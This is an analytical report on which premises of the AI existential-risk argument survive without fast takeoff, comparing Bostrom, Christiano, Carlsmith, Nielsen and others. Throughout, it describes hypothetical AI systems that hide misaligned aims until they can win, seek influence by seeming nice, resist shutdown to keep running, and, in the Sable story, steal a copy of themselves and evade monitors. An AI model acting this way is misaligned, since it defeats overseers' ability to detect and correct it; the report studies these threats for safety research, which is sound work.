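# Which premise carries the AI catastrophe argument once fast takeoff is removed

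## The original argument and what fast takeoff did in it

The AI catastrophe argument is that people will build machines far more intelligent than themselves, those machines will pursue goals nobody intended, and humanity will permanently lose control of its future. The best-known versions come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both expected a fast takeoff, in which AI passes very quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Many people who still accept the conclusion no longer rely on a fast takeoff, and some of their critics think they should have given up the conclusion too.

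Takeoff speed is how long the transition takes. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, or happens in one jump, and people have little time to react. A gradual takeoff lasts years, and AI systems of intermediate ability are widely used along the way.

This report sets fast takeoff aside only for the sake of analysis, because researchers still consider it a real possibility. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked two of them about it in late November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%.

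### The argument in steps

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers did not intend and would reject. Suppose a company wants software that satisfies customers and trains it to earn high satisfaction scores, but the software learns to pursue the scores by any means, including pestering people until they click five stars. Oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it. People read its output, test it before release, watch it in use, retrain it, and turn it off as a last resort. Oversight is probably good enough for the customer-service program, because customers complain and the company fixes the training. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about a system for which no form of oversight would work.

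Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Within decades or centuries, people will build AI with roughly human-level ability across the board.
2. Such AI will soon become superintelligent, which is to say better than people at nearly every kind of thinking that matters.
3. The first superintelligent system will gain a decisive strategic advantage: no government, company or rival machine will be able to stop it doing as it pleases.
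4. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it. A system can be brilliant and want almost anything (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Whatever a system wants in the end, it will usually want some of the same things along the way, such as to keep running and to gather resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. Building capable AI that is not misaligned is much harder than building capable AI that is, and even a small error in an AI's values leads to an outcome with almost nothing of worth in it.
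7. Developers will not discover the error by watching, because a misaligned system that understands its position will behave well until it can win.

So a misaligned system takes control and keeps it. Humanity's permanent loss of control over its future is usually called disempowerment, and Bostrom counted it as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone survived.

The idea of a runaway takeoff is older than the rest of the argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would keep finding further improvements, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom compares the resulting position of humans to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans have an advantage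 the gorillas lacked, because they get to make the first move.

Much of the original argument does not depend on speed. If an AI can be intelligent without having good aims, that is true whether it develops over a century or a weekend. The difficulty of getting its values right doesn't depend on speed either. Speed does matter to the claims about a quick passage to superintelligence, a decisive advantage and the failure of monitoring. It also matters, less obviously, to how much the difficulty of getting the values right should worry us, because a hard problem is less frightening when there is plenty of time to work on it.

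### Why Bostrom expected a quick passage

Bostrom's case for speed starts from a small equation, which Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, sets out in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a steady effort against a steady difficulty, intelligence rises in a straight line. After the point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system's own work, so effort rises with intelligence. If intelligence is I, effort is cI, and recalcitrance is a constant R, then intelligence grows at a rate of cI/R. This is exponential growth, with a doubling every 0.69 × R/c units of time. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion to 1/I, because each gain makes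 the next one easier, the growth rate rises with the square of I and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real machine would reach infinite intelligence, but this accelerating growth explains the word "explosion".

Bostrom thought that AI would attract much more money and talent once it reached human level, increasing the effort to improve it even before crossover. He also thought that improvement might get easier, because a machine that can read could take in the whole internet and a well-funded project could buy many times more hardware. He sorted takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries), and thought a fast or moderate one was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

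Grace does not think the argument holds. The most controversial assumption in Grace's reconstruction is that progress around human level will either be explosive by itself or bring crossover soon. *Superintelligence 6* tests this with the example of Google. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, Google saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google is then improving itself but is still nowhere near crossover. One commenter on the notes objected that a machine able to read at enormous speed would surely have read most of the internet before reaching human level, so it would get no sudden gain from reading it at that point. Language models did take in much of the internet while they were still far below human ability at most things.

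Bostrom's equation leaves open whether takeoff would be fast. Settling that requires numerical estimates of where crossover lies and how steeply effort will rise, and the chapter gives few.

### Three things under one name

Writers use "fast takeoff" to mean at least three things. The first is speed in calendar time, measured in days or years. The second is a discontinuity, a jump from systems that are clearly manageable to systems that clearly are not, with nothing in between. The third is a single project pulling ahead of all the others.

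A jump in ability, rapid progress and one project's lead over the rest do not always occur together. If AI doubled in ability every week for six months, people would be overwhelmed without any jump, since each week's systems would be only twice as good as the last week's. A jump might not leave one project in front, because several laboratories might find the same missing idea in the same month, or one might steal it from another. And a government that shut down every rival project could pull steadily ahead over fifteen years without a jump or rapid progress.

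Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in what is now called the Foom debate. Both expected growth to become much faster, but they disagreed about how sudden, how extreme and how localized the increase would be. *Superintelligence 6* records that Hanson, in a later review of Bostrom's book, criticized the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. When someone says that "fast takeoff is unlikely," it therefore matters whether they are denying that the increase would be sudden, extreme or localized.

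### The three jobs of the jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) picked out three features of Bostrom's case: misalignment as the source of the danger, a sharp jump in capability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski argued that Bostrom needed the jump in three places to reach that conclusion.

First, the jump let a single system gain a decisive advantage. To do as it pleases, a system has to be much more powerful than everything that might oppose it, which in a world full of capable AI includes other AI systems. A jump puts one system far ahead at once, whereas if progress is smooth and rivals are close behind, the leader is only a little better than the runner-up.

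A project could also gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in ability. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one, and both improve at the same steady rate. If ability doubles once a year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles once a week, it doubles 26 times in those six months, and the ratio is about 67 million. "Ability" is a loose quantity, and real rivals copy, steal and buy from one another, so the second figure is not a realistic forecast. But whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is compared with the pace of improvement, so a fast enough continuous takeoff would serve Bostrom's argument as well as a discontinuous one.

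The jump also ruled out trial and error. Engineers mostly make dangerous things safe by building them, watching them fail on a small scale, and fixing what went wrong. This requires failures that people survive and that resemble the failures still to come. A jump provides no such failures, because the last system before it is too weak to teach anyone much about the first system after it. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the opposite assumption that progress is continuous, intermediate systems probably give developers more than one try. Developers may also be able to bootstrap, which means aligning a system about as capable as themselves and then trying to preserve that alignment as they train its successors.

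In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes the practical difference between a fast and a gradual takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. In a gradual one, many parts of the problem appear early in weaker systems that cannot cause a catastrophe, and companies put a lot of ordinary industrial effort into solving those parts. Shlegeris admits to having assumed a fast takeoff for some time without noticing.

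Here too, speed alone could have the same effect as a sudden jump. If AI passed smoothly through every level of ability in ten weeks, developers would have no time to learn from the many intermediate systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about all the problems that very rapid progress would bring, arguing that by default people would have no time for long deliberation and slow trial and error. Years of warning would not guarantee a fix either. Developers might clearly see that a system is misaligned, fail to fix it, and keep selling it because it behaves well enough for present purposes. There is a separate, large dispute about whether people would ever face a single attempt that they could not take back.

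Finally, the jump made it likely that an AI would hide its aims until it could win, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. A misaligned system that is weak has every reason to behave well, since its developers would otherwise correct it, so they can infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it was strong. This story is less plausible without a jump, because some systems along the way should be devious enough to try deception but too clumsy to get away with it. *Continuity Assumptions* presents a scenario in which developers constantly run a large model through "tripwire" tasks designed to tempt it into deceit. If ability grows smoothly, they should catch bungled attempts before they face skilled ones.

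This is the one place where calendar speed is a poor substitute. A takeoff of a few months would still produce systems that deceive clumsily, and an automatic test might catch them even if nobody had much time to think about the results. But this reassurance assumes that AI systems will try to deceive before they are good at it. A system that first learned its deception would probably fail, and only later became skilled, could skip the clumsy attempts and leave nothing for the test to catch.

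Someone can therefore give up the jump without giving up much of the argument. If they expect smooth progress over six months, they keep most of what Bostrom needed for a decisive advantage and for the failure of trial and error. The argument loses all three supports only if the transition takes years and rivals stay close together.

### Garfinkel's criticism and a reply

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became the best-known critic of the classic argument from inside the field after a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He accepts the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis as people usually formulate them. But he argues that they are not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk, although many presentations have treated them as almost sufficient.

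The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent system with terrible aims could exist, but not that the methods companies actually use to train AI will produce one. Even if most possible aims are terrible, that alone is no reason to expect competent developers to build a system that has them. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems whose aims are ambitious enough to make power worth having, so somebody also needs to show that real systems will have such aims. Getting from the two theses to a likely catastrophe requires further claims about how developers build AI, what they can detect, and how much time they will have.

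Garfinkel is harsher about takeoff. If growth is unlikely to increase in a sudden, extreme and localized way, then the classic argument has a premise that is probably false, which is a more serious flaw than a missing premise.

Defenders have answered in two ways. Some accept most of the criticism but think "mistake" is the wrong word. On their view, the early writers had a vague philosophical outline, as founders of a new field often do, and their successors have since filled it in. They think the two theses remain essential to any argument for AI risk, and that the only error was to treat the outline as the finished case. This seems fair as intellectual history, but it does not help anyone who was persuaded by the outline.

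The other answer, which one defender gave in online discussion, is that critics have misjudged how fast a takeoff the argument needs, and that anything from a week to ten years is fast enough. The defender argued that a week and a year both leave far too little time, so the difference between them barely affects the basic argument, though a year would allow some extra precautions. The defender granted that things would look very different if AI spent five years or more in the human range, but thought few people expected this.

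The claim about a week and a year is convincing, for the reasons already given about speed and leads, but the claim about ten years is not. A ten-year takeoff could easily include five years of AI at around human level, which the defender treats as a very different case. Over ten years, it is also hard to see what would prevent trial and error or keep every weaker system from revealing the danger. Developers might be unable to fix the problems they find, or unwilling to stop while their rivals carry on. But the conclusion would then rest on one of those premises, which would need its own argument.

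### Three strengths of conclusion

Garfinkel and his opponents are also not always arguing about the same conclusion. The weakest conclusion is that catastrophe is possible, meaning that no known fact rules it out. A stronger one is that the probability of catastrophe is high enough that a sensible government would plan around it. The strongest is that catastrophe is nearly certain unless people change course. The two theses that Garfinkel accepts largely support the weakest conclusion, and his complaint is about the two stronger conclusions.

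Estimates of a "substantial" risk vary widely. *The Problem*, a later statement of the classic argument that still expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, cites two estimates from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years and, from April 2024, an existential threat of more than 50%. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks there is a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

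The same conversation includes a separate forecast, which covers only what AI will be able to do. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. For a catastrophe of the kind Bostrom described, the system would also have to be misaligned, and people would have to fail to stop it.

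Yudkowsky has long argued that catastrophe is nearly certain, which requires much more confidence in the premises. The classic argument has seven steps. A reader who gives each step a 99% probability, assuming the previous ones hold, gets 93% for the conclusion. At 90% per step the result is 48%, and at 70% it is about 8%. Modest doubt about fast takeoff, repeated across the steps that depend on it, can therefore reduce a near-certain catastrophe to a substantial risk without refuting any step. This multiplication is crude and can also understate the risk, because some of the steps could fail without preventing catastrophe. For example, even if no single system ever gains a decisive advantage, many misaligned systems might still collectively take control.

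## Comparing the versions that do without fast takeoff

In Bostrom's argument, fast takeoff explains how AI systems get the upper hand, why people can't learn from their mistakes, and why nobody sees the danger in time. A restatement is a version of the argument that tries to explain these three things without fast takeoff. There are quite a few restatements, and they differ in their explanations and their conclusions, so the first step is to compare them.

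### The deletion test

The deletion test is one way to find out what a premise contributes. We deny the premise, keep all the others, and see how strong a conclusion still follows.

Suppose somebody argues that an old wooden warehouse will burn down this winter because the wiring will start a fire, the sprinklers don't work, and the fire brigade is forty minutes away, while the building would be gone in twenty. The premise about the sprinklers is necessary, because working sprinklers would put the fire out. The neighbours may have argued for years about how far away the brigade is, but this is only a source of disagreement, since the warehouse would still burn down if the brigade were thirty minutes away. None of the three premises is sufficient, meaning enough for the conclusion even if the others are false. A premise that lava is flowing towards the warehouse would be sufficient.

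The result of the test depends on how far one denies a premise, since a fire brigade five minutes away might save the building when a more distant one might not. Two premises can also each be enough to support the conclusion without the other. If either of two faulty circuits would start a fire, denying them one at a time makes both look harmless, and only denying both together shows that the fire depends on them.

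*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) takes a similar approach to a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise could fail if the science is too hard or humanity bans the research. The second could fail if the systems' goals are harmless, or if people can reliably detect and disable systems with harmful goals. Neither premise includes a claim about speed. The paper cites self-improving AI as one reason to expect extreme power, but adds that millions of roughly human-level systems, in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, might be dangerous enough.

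People often argue about the speed of AI progress even when one side's conclusion doesn't depend on it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and find where the speakers contradict each other. It compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. A root disagreement was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which LeCun's optimistic case requires. Settling it would remove four other disagreements. Yet Yampolskiy's conclusion, in the paper's reconstruction, is that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, which would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. A slow takeoff would make that no easier.

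### Christiano's two routes

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is probably the best-known restatement. Christiano doubts that a malicious AI will take its makers by surprise and quickly overpower everyone, and he describes two other routes to failure, which could happen together.

The first version starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it will widen the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and how well we can pursue the others. Companies will increasingly make their profits by manipulating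 customers and capturing regulators, and eventually by extortion and theft. Police will keep complaints down and create a false sense of security. Investors will own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuade them that they are having an effect.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," people at first notice such problems and improve the measures. As the world gets more complicated, that job becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and the machines that take it over are also pursuing something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers can't agree whether anything has gone wrong, because the process looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

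The second route involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would perform well to gain more of it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goal before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. Christiano worries that this protection runs out. Once a system is that sophisticated and its goal is still slightly off, making it a bit more influence-seeking improves its score as much as making its goal a bit more accurate.

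Such systems would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice is the best way to gain influence. People will notice some failures, such as an automated company disappearing with the money, but if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. Christiano calls this going out with a bang, though it could also happen quietly, with generals one day giving an order that nobody carries out.

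The bang does not require a fast takeoff. AI could improve smoothly for years while dependence on it built up, and the collapse could still take a week. Trial and error also fails for a different reason than in Bostrom's argument, where people get no useful trials. Christiano's developers get as many as they like, but the trials make things worse by rewarding whatever passes the check.

More time could still help. Christiano says that attempts to suppress influence-seeking depend on overseers understanding more than the system they watch, and a gradual takeoff should keep people in that position for longer. People could also use trustworthy AI to check its successors. Christiano replies that automated checkers would come under the same pressure to seek influence, which may be true but needs separate evidence. The essay also calls fast takeoff a key risk factor, and suggests that if takeoff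 were fast enough, the same problems would occur inside a single laboratory instead of across the world. But Christiano was scared even of a takeoff lasting several years.

### Two arguments that need no misaligned AI

On both of Christiano's routes, AI systems pursue something other than what people really want. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks this is the wrong thing to focus on. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines end up using it.

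Superintelligence would speed up science and make expertise easier to obtain. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or harm, as quantum mechanics was in medicine and nuclear weapons. Future discoveries may include what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of people. The main example is an engineered virus. Few people would want to release one, but some might. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. By one historian's account, police found that the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people.

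Nielsen argues that even if developers train their systems to refuse such requests, somebody else will build one that doesn't. Armies will want one, and so will people who dislike limits on what they may know. Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars making an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen also suspects that much alignment research increases the danger, because it makes AI a better product and so attracts more money to build it.

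Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies deal with problems as they come up, as they did with the ozone hole. The response is that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that even experts can misjudge a new technology badly. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

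Nielsen's version of the argument still depends partly on speed. It starts from a world that already has superintelligence, so it doesn't matter how quickly AI got there, but destructive power still has to spread faster than laws and defences. Nielsen's comparison with fire shows why this matters. Anyone can start a fire for free, and in 2014 Americans spent about $273 billion on protection against fires and lost another $55 billion to them. The protection mostly works, but people took millennia to develop it. The other weak point is the assumption that a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen suspects that one does, but admits that this is an intuition and mentions a respected acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely.

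*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* assumes even less, taking no position on whether AI will have goals, whether there will be one system or many, or how fast takeoff will be. It starts by observing that every powerful system people have built so far, from courts to Google's search engine, stops working if you remove the people inside it. AI may soon allow powerful systems that keep working without them.

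People are good at improving things they can tinker with, but they have never been able to tinker with human minds in that way. Once a powerful system has no human parts, people can improve all of it. So human power should grow over years or decades, the usual pace of such improvements, even if people later lose that power to machines. Over the past ten thousand years, growing human power has brought growing existential risk. Nobody seems to be choosing a wise pace for AI, because companies release it about as fast as one would expect from ordinary economic incentives.

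In this version, trial and error works well, and its success creates the danger. The historical step is the weakest because it relies on one long trend in one species, and the essay grants that some rapid gains in power have reduced existential risk. Given this limited evidence, the essay appropriately concludes only that AI is a cause for concern and that people should check whether anyone is dealing with it.

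### The versions side by side

The comparison includes three more restatements. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a six-premise argument about systems that seek power, and does not assume that takeoff is fast or discontinuous, or that it leaves a single actor far ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) concerns institutions that hand control to AI bit by bit under competitive pressure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. The table's row for that book relies on Kraus's Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Christiano has two rows because his two routes fill the gaps differently.

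| Version | In place of a decisive advantage | In place of no trial and error | In place of hidden aims | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first route | Human reasoning can't compete with machine-made strategies | Trials improve only what people can measure | Nothing hidden; the figures look good | People slowly lose influence over the future |
| *What failure looks like*, second route | Many systems fail together once society depends on them | Trials favour systems that seem nice | Systems behave well while it pays | Sudden and permanent loss of control |
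| Carlsmith | Many systems' power-seeking adds up | People fix symptoms, or deploy despite warnings | Systems behave well in tests so as to be deployed | Permanent disempowerment by 2070: about 5% likely, later raised to over 10% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as reported by Kraus | Superintelligence outthinks all of humanity | Lessons from safe systems don't carry over to dangerous ones | Nobody can read the goals that training produces | Everyone dies |
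| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions hand over control step by step | Competition punishes those who hold back | Nothing hidden | Humanity gradually loses control |
| Nielsen | Many people gain enormous destructive power | Institutions adapt too slowly | Nothing hidden; some people want destruction | A serious risk that most people die |
| *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* | Humans themselves gain power quickly | Trial and error works, which is why power grows | Nothing hidden | AI is a cause for concern |

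Every row requires AI to become very capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. People rarely discuss this premise when they compare versions of the argument, perhaps because both sides usually grant it, but the argument in every row would be much weaker if AI stopped improving well short of human ability.

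Every version in the table also assumes that people fail to put things right in time. That is hardly a separate premise, since any catastrophe involves a failure to prevent it, so the reasons for the failure are more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares think test results won't carry over, Carlsmith expects some people to go ahead despite the warnings, and Nielsen thinks institutions are too slow. Competition appears in some form in every version, but its importance varies widely. In *Gradual Disempowerment* it drives the whole process, whereas for Yudkowsky and Soares it mainly explains why companies would build superintelligence.

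Some of the seven versions do not assume misaligned AI. If AI systems will not have bad goals, then Carlsmith's argument, Christiano's second route, and the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares all fail, but Nielsen's argument and the minimalist one are unaffected. Even fewer versions rely on hidden aims, which four of the seven do not need.

Similarly, only one of the ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in 2024 by the research group AI Impacts, is mainly about speed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to driving a car with perfect brakes but no time to react. Even this argument doesn't strictly need a fast takeoff, because in one version the claim is only that AI systems will act much faster than the people they replace, which could be true after a takeoff lasting decades. AI Impacts also warns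 that the ten arguments often describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. The seven rows overlap in the same way, so they aren't seven independent reasons for worry.

### Whether the conclusion stays the same

The rows differ most in the last column. In some versions, only the route to catastrophe changes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, where one abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, with accumulative risks, where smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks gradually weaken society until a further shock brings it down. Both end in a collapse from which humanity can't recover, so a defender who switches from decisive to accumulative risks keeps the original conclusion.

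It is harder to say whether Christiano's first route is a catastrophe, because people grow richer while their wishes matter less and less. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, and a loss of control in which AI holds political power but people keep a good deal of personal freedom. They count only the first three as existential. Christiano's first route might not qualify by that standard, but it might under Carlsmith's sixth premise, which counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

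The claims also differ in strength. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, an estimate that includes the chance that alignment succeeds. Christiano thought the loss would be close to 100% if alignment definitely failed as badly as possible. According to *The Problem*, the leaders of Yudkowsky's institute put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively. A premise that supports Christiano's estimate could easily be far too weak to support theirs.

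Whether the argument survives without fast takeoff depends on which conclusion is meant. Nielsen's argument and the minimalist one offer little support for the conclusion that humans permanently lose control to AI, since Nielsen's catastrophe could happen with people still in control. Nearly every row supports the weaker conclusion that AI is dangerous enough to worry about, but the rows don't reach it through a single premise carried over from Bostrom. The rows other than Nielsen's and the minimalist one share roughly the same conclusion, and it makes sense to look for one premise that replaced fast takeoff only among those.

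### The Lawfare review's three questions

Kraus's review gives a comparable list of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares did not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

On the first, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small errors can be fatal and hard to correct. They also compare AI training with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. Kraus finds such analogies informative but not decisive. Evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, run tests and change course. AI might also help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find the answers on its own would already be too dangerous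 to trust, which Kraus thinks is possible but far from certain.

The second question corresponds to the table's column on decisive advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a system called Sable that hides its reasoning, steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Better precautions might have stopped it at each step. Companies could guard their models more closely, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything the system writes. By then the world might also contain billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another against humans, but that assumes alignment has failed for them too. The answer to the second question therefore depends partly on the first.

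The third question may bring fast takeoff back into the argument. In the story, nobody does serious safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. Kraus finds it implausible that society would pay so little attention. Developers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under a "different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus can't see why they expect such a clear divide, and suggests that they may be assuming a sharp jump in intelligence past some threshold, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If so, their version still depends on a discontinuity and shouldn't count as a restatement. To stay in the table, it needs a reason why lessons from weaker systems would stop applying even if AI improved smoothly.

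## Measuring how much each premise matters

Kraus suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on a jump in capability. One way to test this is to assign each premise a probability and see how much changing it affects the probability of the conclusion. Carlsmith estimated probabilities for six premises in 2021, and a dozen reviewers and a panel of forecasters later gave their own estimates for the same six. These estimates show where people disagreed at the time but not who was right, and most are now several years old.

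### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises describe events before 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Possibility (65%): people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The systems will also make plans and understand what they could do with power.
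2. Incentives (80%): people will have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Damage (65%): some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
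5. Disempowerment (40%): this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The product of the premises' probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. A May 2022 note raised the estimate to more than 10% but gives only the new total, so it isn't clear which premises Carlsmith had come to think more likely. The original estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. Choosing low values for every premise gave about 1%, and choosing high values gave about 40%.

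Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a fast takeoff, but takeoff speed still affects his probability estimates. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than human disempowerment, and Carlsmith especially doubts that such damage would lead to disempowerment if takeoff is slow. His 40% estimate for disempowerment is therefore an average over fast and slow takeoffs.

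To run the deletion test on fast takeoff, we would need the probability of disempowerment in a slow takeoff, which Carlsmith doesn't give. Suppose, for illustration, that fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and would make disempowerment 80% likely. For the average across fast and slow takeoffs to be 40%, disempowerment would have to be about 23% likely in a slow one. Removing fast takeoff would then lower the total from 5.1% to 2.9%.

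### Why the product can't pick out one premise

Halving any of the six numbers halves the total, and setting any of them to zero makes the total zero. In that sense all six premises matter equally, and we can't tell from the multiplication alone which one carries the argument.

The lower a premise's probability, the more Carlsmith's total would rise if that premise were certain. If alignment difficulty were certain, the total would go from 5.1% to 12.8%. Making disempowerment certain would have the same effect, because both premises start at 40%. Certainty about either possibility or damage would give 7.9%, and certainty about incentives would give 6.4%. The last premise is already at 95%, so making it certain would give only 5.4%.

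This exercise ranks the premises by how much Carlsmith doubts them, not by how much the argument needs them. A premise that everybody accepts will therefore always look unimportant. The last premise ranks lowest, yet anyone who thinks a world run by machines would be good can reject the conclusion by rejecting that premise alone.

The exercise also changes one premise at a time, while fast takeoff could affect several together. A fast takeoff might leave too little time to solve alignment, make serious accidents more likely, and prevent people from recovering from them. If it made premises 3, 4 and 5 all certain, Carlsmith's total would rise to 49%, almost ten times the original and higher than making any single premise certain would raise it.

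### The reviewers' numbers

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities. The table shows eleven of the reviewers, with Carlsmith for comparison, in order of their overall estimates. All figures are percentages. The anonymous twelfth reviewer left one premise blank, may have misread another, and put the overall risk below 0.001%.

| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
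|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
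| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, worked mainly with a shorter, three-premise version of the argument and got 77% from it. His six numbers in the table are rough estimates from later in the same comments, and they multiply to 69%. Kokotajlo's overall figure isn't the product of his six numbers either, since they multiply to only 44%.

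The highest estimate is millions of times the lowest, and people with similar totals often disagree about the individual premises. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought such systems probably wouldn't be possible by 2070 but would very likely do enormous damage if people built and deployed them. The anonymous reviewer thought they would almost certainly be possible, but that warnings and corrections would probably prevent the damage.

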